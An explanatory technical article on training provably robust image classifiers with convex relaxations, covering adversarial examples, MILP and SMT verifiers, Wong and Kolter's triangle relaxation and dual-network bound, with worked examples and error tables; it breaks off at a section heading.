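# Training provably robust neural networks with convex relaxations, and the limits of the method

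## What does it mean to prove that a classifier is robust?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input within a stated limit will alter the class the program assigns. Researchers began to look for such guarantees for neural networks after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained image classifiers that come with proofs of robustness. They used a convex relaxation, which replaces the complicated set of outputs a network can produce on altered inputs with a larger, simpler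 set whose worst case is easier to bound.

Researchers wanted proofs because defences without them kept failing. Defensive distillation, an early hardening technique, worked until two researchers designed attacks against it. Attackers broke many of the defences submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before the review period ended. A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, but a proof covers every attack within its stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

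### Scores, margins and the ball around an image

Most of the networks in this literature are feedforward ReLU networks. Each layer takes a list of numbers z from the layer before it and computes ẑ = Wz + b, where W and b are the weights and biases learned in training. Each neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ẑ), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU's input ẑ is called the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The network assigns the class with the highest logit.

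The margin between the true class and another class is the true class's logit minus the other's. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network classifies the input correctly when all nine are positive. Proving robustness means proving that all nine stay positive for every permitted change to the input.

We have to choose which changes to an image x to permit. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which contains every image x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, or about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A person would see faint grey noise and still read the digit. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten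 classes. Its usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which let each colour value of each pixel change by up to two or eight steps, or under 1% and about 3% of the range.

The attacker can make all of these small changes at once and choose the direction of each. For a linear score with weights w, the worst change in the ball lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so many small changes can add up to a large drop in the score.

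### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of robust training into one formula. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. Robust training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

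minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause, and the outer minimization trains the network to reduce it. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation in the ball can make the network misclassify it. But the inner maximum is hard to find because the loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, and no simple method is guaranteed to find the highest.

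Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to look for an adversarial example. The search starts at a random point in the ball around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that is now outside the allowed range to the edge of that range, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this search on each training image and trains the network on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues obtained an MNIST network with more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks and a CIFAR-10 network with 46%. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with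 higher loss might exist.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a peak. PGD, run for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, found no misclassified image within radius 0.1 of an MNIST "eight" for a small convolutional network. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a "two". PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so it can prove that a network is vulnerable at an image by finding a misclassified perturbation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust there. Proving robustness requires an upper bound or an exhaustive search.

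### Why an exact answer is expensive

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a network with only linear neurons is robust, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

If a neuron subtracts one pixel from another, both pixels are at 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, the pre-activation can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The neuron may then be on or off, and is called unstable. If the first pixel is at 0.8 instead, the pre-activation lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the neuron is on throughout the ball and a verifier can treat it as a linear function. The ends of these ranges are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, and much of the work in verification goes into computing them tightly.

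Each unstable neuron can be either on or off. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unstable neuron, it only has to minimise a linear function under linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. But k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 100.

Exact verifiers search these combinations without listing them all. One family uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines logical case-splitting with arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex algorithm for linear programs in this way, so that it splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The other main family uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which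 allows some variables in a linear program to take whole values only. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a switch a that is either 0 or 1. With pre-activation ẑ between bounds l and u, and output z, the constraints are

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − a)

Setting a to 0 forces z = 0, and setting it to 1 forces z = ẑ. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into an ordinary linear program, but the answer is no longer exact. The resulting constraint is the triangle relaxation, which Wong and Kolter use.

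A clever method might skip nearly all of the combinations, but complexity theory gives evidence that no method can always do so. Katz and colleagues showed how to write any instance of 3-SAT as a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then one ReLU is enough to evaluate the clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up its n clause values, and the sum can reach n only if the formula has a solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most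 computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The original proof had gaps, including one in the step that was supposed to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and confirmed the result. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is in co-NP and is believed to be just as intractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result even to networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input region that has an interior, such as an ℓ∞ ball.

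Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the smallest change that fools a network of n neurons within a factor much better than ln n. The size of a change here is the sum of its absolute values over all coordinates. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, argues that the hard cases do not depend on contrived weights. Under a standard assumption, it concludes, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network after small random noise has altered all its weights. Like the other theorems, this one concerns worst-case networks, so it does not imply that the networks people train are usually hard to verify.

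In practice, verification time varies widely. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest damaging change for a single input to a 300-neuron network. Yet Tjeng and colleagues ran their MILP verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and reached the 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. The way a network is trained accounts for much of the difference. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each, at radius 0.1. The one trained with Wong and Kolter's method had on average 121 unstable neurons per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The one trained against PGD had 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

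### Bracketing the true error

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof that an example is robust or a counterexample. MILP and SMT verifiers are complete. An incomplete verifier is faster and its proofs are valid, but it may fail to prove that a robust example is robust, because it checks a larger set of outputs than the network can actually produce. Wong and Kolter's linear program and the interval bounds that Gowal and colleagues use are both incomplete.

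Papers in this field report up to three error rates for a network. Clean error is the share of unaltered test examples that it misclassifies. Attack error is the share that it misclassifies under a particular attack, usually PGD. Certified error, which papers also call verified or robust error, is the share for which a verifier found no proof of correct classification within the radius. Since leaving the image alone counts as one of the attacker's options, the rates always stand in this order:

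clean error ≤ attack error ≤ true worst-case error ≤ certified error

The true robust error is known for a few networks. Tjeng and colleagues studied four networks of the same small convolutional design, each trained by Wong and Kolter's method for a different radius. For each network and each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, they determined whether an allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify the image.

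| Radius ε | Clean error | PGD attack error | True worst-case error | Certified error (Wong and Kolter's bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At radius 0.1, the upper and lower bounds on the true error are close. PGD missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000, and the linear program failed to certify 144 robust ones. At 0.4, PGD missed almost ten percentage points of the true error, and the certificate overstated it by more than thirteen. Training for robustness at the larger radius also raised the error on clean images from under 2% to 26%.

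Certified error depends on the verifier as well as the network. A complete verifier with a time limit leaves some images undecided, and Gowal and colleagues count those as vulnerable so that the figure remains a valid upper bound. A lower certified error than an earlier paper's may therefore come from a more robust network, or from a stronger verifier applied to a similar network.

### The limits of the guarantee

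A certificate covers one ball of radius ε around one image, so it doesn't cover a change that moves even a single pixel by more than ε. Many changes that a person would hardly notice are that large. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns black pixels white along the edge of every stroke, a change far larger than 0.1. Rotation and rescaling have the same effect, and Wong and Kolter mention earlier work that fooled classifiers with such changes. The ℓ∞ ball is a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and both Mądry and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues leave a better definition to future research. The stand-in also fails when the radius is large, because the ball then includes images that look different to a person. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be right about all of them.

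The certified error of a network is a statistic over a test set. It is a rough guide to how often new images of the same kind can be certified, but it guarantees nothing about any one of them. The verifier has to check each new image separately, and without the true label it can prove only that the network's prediction is the same throughout the ball. Wong and Kolter point out that this prediction may still be wrong. For example, a network that classified every image as a seven would pass this check at any radius.

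## How can a linear program certify a ReLU network?

A network with ten classes turns an image into ten logits, which we can picture as a single point in ten-dimensional space. As the image varies within its ball, the point moves. Wong and Kolter call the set of all points it can reach the adversarial polytope:

Z(x) = { f(x + Δ) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here f(x + Δ) is the list of logits for the altered image. A verifier has to find the smallest margin in this set.

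Minimising the margin over the reachable set would be easy if the set were convex, meaning that it contained the straight segment between any two of its points. A margin is a linear function of the logits, and minimising a linear function over a convex set with flat sides is a linear program. But ReLUs can make the set non-convex. Consider a network with one input t, between −1 and 1, and two outputs, t and max(0, t). Its reachable set is a bent line that runs from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 1). No input produces (0, 0.5), the midpoint between the two ends, so the set is not convex. In a larger network, the set consists of many flat pieces, up to one for each combination of neurons that are on and off.

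Wong and Kolter therefore search a larger convex set that contains the polytope. If no point in the larger set gives a rival class the higher logit, no point in the polytope does either. The larger set has to be simple enough to search quickly, but the points it adds outside the polytope can make the proof fail even when the network is robust at that input.

### Replacing the bend with a triangle

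The construction works one neuron at a time. Suppose we know lower and upper bounds l and u on a neuron's pre-activation ẑ. If l is at least 0, the neuron's output z equals ẑ, and if u is at most 0, z equals 0. A linear program can include either equation exactly.

For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, and the graph of the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains this line must contain the triangle with those three corners. The triangle also contains the line, whose two pieces are two of its sides, so it is the smallest convex set that will do. Its three sides give three inequalities:

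z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l)

The third describes the long upper side. That side rises by u over a width of u − l, so its height at ẑ is u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation overstates the neuron's output most at ẑ = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). With bounds of −2 and 2 this error can reach 1, and with bounds of −0.2 and 0.2 it can reach only 0.1. The error is also small when only one bound is close to zero. A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 2 is unstable, but its error is at most about 0.095.

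Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the triangle inside a complete solver called Planet. Planet searches over the on and off states of the neurons and uses the relaxed linear program to rule out combinations. If the program has no solution after Planet fixes the states of a few neurons, no choice of states for the remaining neurons can produce a counterexample, so Planet can skip those combinations. A loose relaxation slows Planet down, but the answer is still exact because Planet can keep fixing neurons until no triangles remain. Wong and Kolter do not search this way, so any looseness in the triangles carries over into the certificate.

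Some later papers, including *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), call the triangle the Planet relaxation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses the triangle's upper side to bound unstable neurons from above, but replaces the two lower sides with a single line through the origin, z ≥ αẑ, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

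### Finding the bounds

The triangle depends on l and u, so these bounds must be computed first. In the first layer they are easy to compute exactly, because each pre-activation is a linear function of the image and can rise or fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

Deeper layers are harder to bound because their inputs depend on one another. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence and lets every input to a neuron take its worst value at once, so its bounds are valid but often far too wide. Wong and Kolter tested it on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. At radius 0.05, the first output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85. Their convex set matched this range closely, while interval arithmetic gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47.

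The linear program can supply better bounds itself. *Lecture 13* (2019), a set of university course notes on certified defences, describes the procedure. Once we have bounds for the first few layers, we write the relaxed program for that part of the network and use it to maximise and minimise each pre-activation in the next layer. The resulting bounds define the triangles for that layer, and we repeat the process until we reach the logits. Ehlers started with interval arithmetic and then tightened the bounds with linear programs. The procedure requires solving two programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

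Loose bounds never make a proof invalid. They only enlarge the triangles, and the true behaviour of the network stays inside.

### The program and its possible answers

The variables of the full program are the input and the values before and after every ReLU. The objective is the true class's logit minus the logit of one rival class, and the program minimises it subject to these constraints:

- each input coordinate stays within ε of its original value;
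- each layer's pre-activations equal Wz + b;
- each neuron that is always on has z = ẑ, and each one that is always off has z = 0;
- each unstable neuron satisfies its three triangle inequalities.

The verifier solves one linear program for each rival class, nine for an MNIST image, because the smallest of several margins is not a linear function.

If all nine optima are positive, the image has a certificate. Every input in the ball, together with the values it produces in the network, satisfies all the constraints. The feasible set therefore includes every real attack along with many impossible ones, so the minimum can't be higher than the true smallest margin.

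A negative optimum is inconclusive, because the real network may be unable to produce the point that achieves it. *Lecture 13* allows a relaxed verifier to return "yes", "no" or "maybe". A relaxation on its own can give only "yes" or "maybe", but the verifier can also run the input from the program's solution through the real network. If the network misclassifies that input, it is a counterexample and the verifier can return "no".

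### An example with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both 0 at the original point, and a radius of 1, so that each can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. It has two hidden neurons:

z1 = max(0, x1 + x2),  z2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

Suppose the margin of the true class over its only rival is 3.5 − z1 − z2. The attacker wants to make z1 + z2 as large as possible.

If both neurons are on, then z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is that neuron's pre-activation, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The true maximum of the sum is therefore 2, and the true smallest margin is 1.5.

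Now take the relaxation. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper side of each triangle is z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

z1 + z2 ≤ (ẑ1 + ẑ2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The program can reach this limit. At x = (1, 0) both pre-activations equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5 where the real neuron gives 1. The sum is then 3 and the program's optimum is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. This understates the true smallest margin by 1, but it is positive, so it certifies the point. (Interval arithmetic would allow a sum of 4 and certify nothing.)

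If the constant in the margin were 2.5 instead, the true smallest margin would be 0.5 and the network would still be robust, but the program would return −0.5, so it can't certify this. The program's solution, x = (1, 0), has a margin of 0.5 in the real network, so it isn't a counterexample either. The verifier can only return "maybe".

The error arises even though each triangle is the best possible convex relaxation of its own neuron. A point on the upper side of a triangle is a mixture of the two ends of that side. For the first neuron, the point (1, 1.5) is three quarters of (2, 2) and one quarter of (−2, 0), and only the inputs x = (1, 1) and x = (−1, −1) produce those ends. The second neuron's point is the same mixture of its own ends, which only x = (1, −1) and x = (−1, 1) produce. The program doesn't require the two mixtures to use the same inputs. Salman and colleagues stress that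 the triangle's being optimal for a single ReLU does not make it optimal for the whole network.

### How loose the program is in practice

Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon, ran the program on a slightly larger example. The group used ordinary training to teach a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to separate twelve points in the plane, then solved the linear program for each point at radius 0.08. It certified eight of the twelve. For three of the others, the network's decision boundary cut through the ball. A plot of the boundary showed that the fourth was safe, even though the program's optimum was negative.

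The gap grows with the radius because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable and widens the bounds of those already unstable. Wong and Kolter plotted the true polytope and their convex set for random networks with two outputs. At radius 0.05 the two nearly coincided, but by 0.25 the convex set was much larger. If the ball is so small that no neuron is unstable, the network is linear within it and the program is exact.

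The relaxation is usually too loose to be useful for image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network normally, to a clean error of 1.07%, then tried to certify its test images at radius 0.1 using a lower bound on the linear program's optimum that can be computed without a solver. They could not certify any of the images. PGD fooled the network on 81.68% of them, so as many as 18% may have been robust even though the method could not prove it.

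Training against the bound can tighten it. On a dataset of human activities recorded by motion sensors, Wong and Kolter trained networks with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons at radii from 0.05 to 1. The certified error was never more than 0.6 percentage points above the error under a simple one-step gradient attack, so the bound was nearly exact. Some of this agreement is less meaningful, because at radius 1 the clean, attack and certified errors were all 81.80%, as we would expect from a network that gives every input the same answer. The bound was also much looser for the deeper MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues analysed exactly at radius 0.4.

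### Flagging suspicious inputs

A new image comes without a true label, so a certificate can cover only the predicted class. Wong and Kolter use such certificates to detect attacks by flagging every incoming image that their system cannot certify. They state that this procedure has zero false negatives, meaning that it never fails to flag an adversarial example.

Suppose the network classifies an image x* correctly, and an attacker changes it by at most ε into an image x that the network misclassifies. Because distance is symmetric, x* also lies within ε of x, and the network assigns the two images different classes. A certificate for x would guarantee that the network assigns every image within ε of x the same class as x, so x cannot have one and the system flags it.

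This guarantee covers only perturbations within ε of an example that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies the original image, or the attacker changes the image by more than ε, the altered copy may receive a certificate for the wrong class and pass.

The system also raises false alarms on unaltered images. Wong and Kolter's robustly trained MNIST network misclassifies 1.80% of the unaltered test images and has a certified error of 5.82% at radius 0.1. The difference, about 4% of all images, is the share that the network classifies correctly but the system flags anyway. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small pictures of clothing, the same calculation gives nearly 13%. With the normally trained MNIST network, the system would flag every digit that the network classifies correctly.

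A better verifier would remove only some of these alarms. Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for an MNIST network of the same kind with the same certified error. For about 2.5% of the images, the network's classification was correct but some permitted change would have made it wrong, so even an exact verifier would raise an alarm. The remaining alarms, on 1.4% of the images, came from the looseness of the relaxation.

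An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose. The system checks the ball of radius ε around the image it receives, so if the attacker has moved that image by ε, the ball extends up to 2ε from the original. A certificate for the original at radius ε guarantees that the network gives the right answer on the altered image, but not that the altered image will pass the check.

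## How can the certificate be computed fast enough to train on?

Training uses every image many times, and a linear-programming solver is far too slow for that. The small convolutional MNIST network in Wong and Kolter's experiments has 4,804 ReLUs, of which 1,668 lie beyond the first layer and need two linear programs each for their bounds. With nine more for the margins, one image takes over 3,300 linear programs, and one pass through the 60,000 training images takes about 200 million. The weights also change after every small batch of images, so earlier solutions soon go out of date.

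Wong and Kolter use a single backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes a gradient, to compute a lower bound on each program's optimum without a solver. They then train the network to raise that bound.

### Any dual solution gives a valid bound

Every linear program that minimises an objective has a dual, a second linear program that maximises a different objective. A candidate solution to the dual assigns a weight to each constraint of the original program. If we multiply each constraint by its weight and add the results, we get a new inequality that every permitted point must satisfy. With suitable weights, this inequality gives a lower bound on the original objective.

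The calculation for the two-neuron network was of this kind. It combined the upper sides of the two triangles with the limit on x1 to show, without a solver, that the margin 3.5 − z1 − z2 is at least 0.5. A weaker combination, using only z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2, shows that the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't certify robustness because it allows the margin to be negative.

Weak duality is the rule that no dual candidate can give a bound above the original program's minimum. Every dual candidate therefore gives a valid lower bound on the minimum margin, so a verifier can use the first reasonable one and stop. Stopping a solver early on the original program doesn't give such a bound, because the best point found so far may have a margin well above the minimum. For linear programs, the best dual candidate gives exactly the original minimum.

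### The dual network

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 shows that the dual of their program has the form of a neural network that runs backwards. Let c be a list with 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 for every other class, so that c multiplied by the logits is the margin. Number the weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on from the input to the logits. The dual network starts at the logits with the signal ν = −c and sends it back through each layer's weights:

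ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ νᵢ₊₁

The transpose Wᵀ carries numbers backwards along the same connections that W uses to carry them forwards. At each hidden neuron, the arriving signal ν̂ becomes an outgoing signal ν:

- if the neuron is always on, ν = ν̂;
- if it is always off, ν = 0;
- if it is unstable, ν = u/(u − l) · [ν̂]₊ − α · [ν̂]₋.

Here [ν̂]₊ is max(0, ν̂) and [ν̂]₋ is max(0, −ν̂). α can be anything from 0 to 1 and can differ from neuron to neuron. Locus Lab points out that this is almost the same computation as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Both pass the signal through neurons that are on and block it at neurons that are off. They differ only at the unstable neurons, where this computation lets part of the signal through.

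The signal at a neuron measures how fast the margin falls as the neuron's output rises. If the signal is positive, the attacker gains by pushing the output up, and the upper side of the triangle limits how far it can go. That side has slope u/(u − l), the factor in the formula. If the signal is negative, the attacker gains by pushing the output down. Every line z = αẑ with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so any of them can serve as the lower bound. Salman and colleagues interpret α as the slope of the line chosen.

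The bound itself is

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ · bᵢ − x · ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l[ν]₊

The first sum runs over the layers and the last over all the unstable neurons. The first two terms together are the margin that the unaltered image x would have if each unstable neuron multiplied its input by its slope.

The third term is the most the attacker can take away by changing the pixel values. The signal that reaches the input, ν̂₁, has one entry per pixel, and ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those entries. The term has the same formula as the worst change to a linear score.

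The fourth term accounts for the height of the triangles. The upper side of each triangle crosses the vertical axis at −ul/(u − l). A positive signal ν̂ times this height equals −l·ν, so J must fall by that amount. Adding l[ν]₊ lowers J because l is negative. The floor passes through the origin, so a negative signal causes no such reduction. If no neuron is unstable, the fourth term disappears and J is the exact smallest margin.

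### The example by hand

In the two-neuron network, both inputs are 0 at the original point, the radius is 1, and both neurons have bounds of −2 and 2. The margin is 3.5 − z1 − z2, so it falls by 1 when either neuron's output rises by 1. The signal at the hidden layer is therefore (1, 1).

Both neurons are unstable and both signals are positive, so each signal is multiplied by u/(u − l) = 2/4, giving (1/2, 1/2). The first neuron adds the two inputs and the second subtracts x2 from x1. In the backward pass, x1 therefore receives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and x2 receives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the signal at the input is (1, 0).

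The constant 3.5 is the only bias, and the original point contributes nothing because it is zero. Moving the inputs costs the radius times 1 + 0, which is 1. Each triangle costs 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the two together cost 2. The result is

J = 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5

This equals the linear program's optimum, against a true smallest margin of 1.5.

The same method works for balls of other shapes. If the attacker may change the image by at most ε in Euclidean distance (an ℓ2 ball), the Euclidean length of ν̂₁ replaces the sum of absolute values. In general, the norm used for an ℓp ball is its dual, the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 would narrow both neurons' bounds to about −1.41 and 1.41, and J would rise to about 1.09, while the true smallest margin would still be 1.5.

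### Why Wong and Kolter fix α

The best α gives the linear program's optimum, but finding it means solving an optimization problem for every image and every rival class. Wong and Kolter instead set α to u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron. Each of these neurons then multiplies positive and negative signals by the same fixed factor. The backward pass becomes a chain of matrix multiplications and is therefore linear in the starting signal.

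The lower bound is now parallel to the upper side of the triangle. The region between the two lines is a parallelogram with twice the triangle's area, and part of it lies below zero, which a ReLU output can't reach.

In the worked example, fixing the slope does not loosen the bound, because both signals are positive and α is never used. α does matter if the margin is changed to 0.5 + z1 + z2, so that the attacker wants both outputs to be small. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the smallest margin is 0.5, and the linear program finds it. The signal at the hidden layer is now (−1, −1). With α = 1/2 it becomes (−1/2, −1/2), the signal at the input is (−1, 0), and J = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The fixed slope therefore fails to certify a point that the linear program certifies. A slope of 0 would have given the correct value of 0.5, and a slope of 1 would have given −1.5.

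Fast-Lin chooses the same slope as Wong and Kolter, while CROWN uses a slope of 1 for each neuron where u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes this search as treating the slope α as a continuous variable and running separately for lower and upper bounds, because the best slopes for the two may differ. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses a fast gradient-based procedure to tighten linear bounds inside a complete verifier. Such a search can stop at any time, since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but it adds an inner loop for every image.

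### Bounds for every neuron

Before we can run the dual network, we need bounds on the pre-activation of every hidden neuron. We can compute them with the dual network itself instead of solving two linear programs per neuron. If we start the backward pass at a neuron instead of at the logits, J is a lower bound on that neuron's pre-activation. Starting with the opposite sign gives the upper bound.

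Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer containing a neuron with pre-activation z1 + z2. With fixed slopes, the two calculations above give bounds of −1 and 3 for this neuron. Its true range is 0 to 2, so it is never off, but the verifier would class it as unstable and relax it unnecessarily. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 4, which is tighter at the lower end and looser at the upper end.

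A separate backward pass for every neuron would repeat a great deal of work. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 uses the linearity of the dual network to find all the bounds in one sweep from the input to the output:

1. Compute the first hidden layer's bounds exactly from its weights.
2. Sort that layer's neurons into on, off and unstable, and give each its factor of 1, 0 or u/(u − l).
3. Multiply by these factors and by the next layer's weights. This gives the effect of every pixel, and of every unstable neuron so far, on each pre-activation in the next layer.
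4. Compute the next layer's bounds from these effects with the formula for J.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the last layer.

The algorithm can reuse the same products for every target neuron only because the slopes are fixed. If the factor at a neuron depended on the sign of the signal, it could differ from one target neuron to the next. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) describes linear dual layers as trading tightness for speed.

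Even so, the sweep takes a lot of computation. The effects of the biases add up, so the algorithm can send one vector through the network to compute their total. For the pixels, however, the bound uses the sum of the absolute values of their effects. Adding the effects together on the way would let positive and negative ones cancel, so the algorithm has to send a separate vector through the network for every pixel. For the same reason, the terms l[ν]₊ require another vector for every unstable neuron.

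The MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image. Adding the 784 pixels gives about 900 vectors per image, compared with one for an ordinary network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it needs 3,072 vectors plus one for each unstable neuron.

The computation grows with the square of the network's size in the worst case. If we double the number of pixels and the number of neurons in each layer, the algorithm sends twice as many vectors through a network with twice as many neurons. Training also requires keeping the intermediate results in memory to compute gradients. According to Wong and colleagues, the small convolutional MNIST network took hours and gigabytes of memory to train this way. They later removed the quadratic growth with random projections, which estimate the sums from a fixed number of vectors.

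### From the bound to a training loss

A certificate says whether an image is safe, but training needs a loss that falls gradually as the network improves. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 2 provides one. For each class i, compute the bound Jᵢ on the margin of the true class over class i, with 0 for the true class itself. Then −Jᵢ is the most by which class i's logit can exceed the true class's logit anywhere in the ball. The theorem puts these numbers in place of the network's logits:

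max { L(f(x + Δ), y) : ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ≤ L(−J, y)

On the left is the inner maximum from Mądry and colleagues' formula, and the right-hand side bounds it from above.

The inequality holds for any loss that depends only on the differences between logits and never decreases when the logit of an incorrect class increases. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. A count of mistakes also meets them, and for that loss the inequality gives the certified error.

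In the first version of the example, the original point has a margin of 3.5 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.03. The worst real attack reduces the margin to 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.20. With J = 0.5, the bound on the loss is 0.47.

With more than two classes, the bound on the loss is loose for another reason. Each Jᵢ allows for the attack that helps class i most, and these attacks may be different images. A real attacker has to choose one image, which may not raise all the rivals' logits to their limits at once. This doesn't affect the certificate, which only requires every margin to stay positive.

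Training on this loss works much like ordinary training. For each batch of images, the program computes the pre-activation bounds layer by layer, runs the dual network once for each rival class, and passes the values −Jᵢ to the cross-entropy loss. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates the weights.

Backpropagation works because the bound consists of matrix products, absolute values, positive parts and the fractions u/(u − l), which all have gradients except at isolated kinks like the one in a ReLU. The pre-activation bounds also depend on the weights, so gradient descent can adjust early layers to tighten the bounds of later ones. The loss doesn't jump when a neuron changes category. As l rises to 0, the neuron's factor approaches 1 and the term l[ν]₊ vanishes, as for a neuron that is always on. As u falls to 0, the factor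 approaches 0, as for a neuron that is always off.

Locus Lab trained a network on the dual bound, using the twelve points and network design from its earlier example. In that example, the linear program had certified eight of the points for an ordinarily trained network. By step 2,000 the new network classified all twelve points correctly, but two still had no certificate. By step 3,500 all twelve had certificates, even though the dual bound is never tighter than the linear program. These were the training points, so the result shows that the optimization works but not that certificates extend to new data.

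### How training tightens the bound

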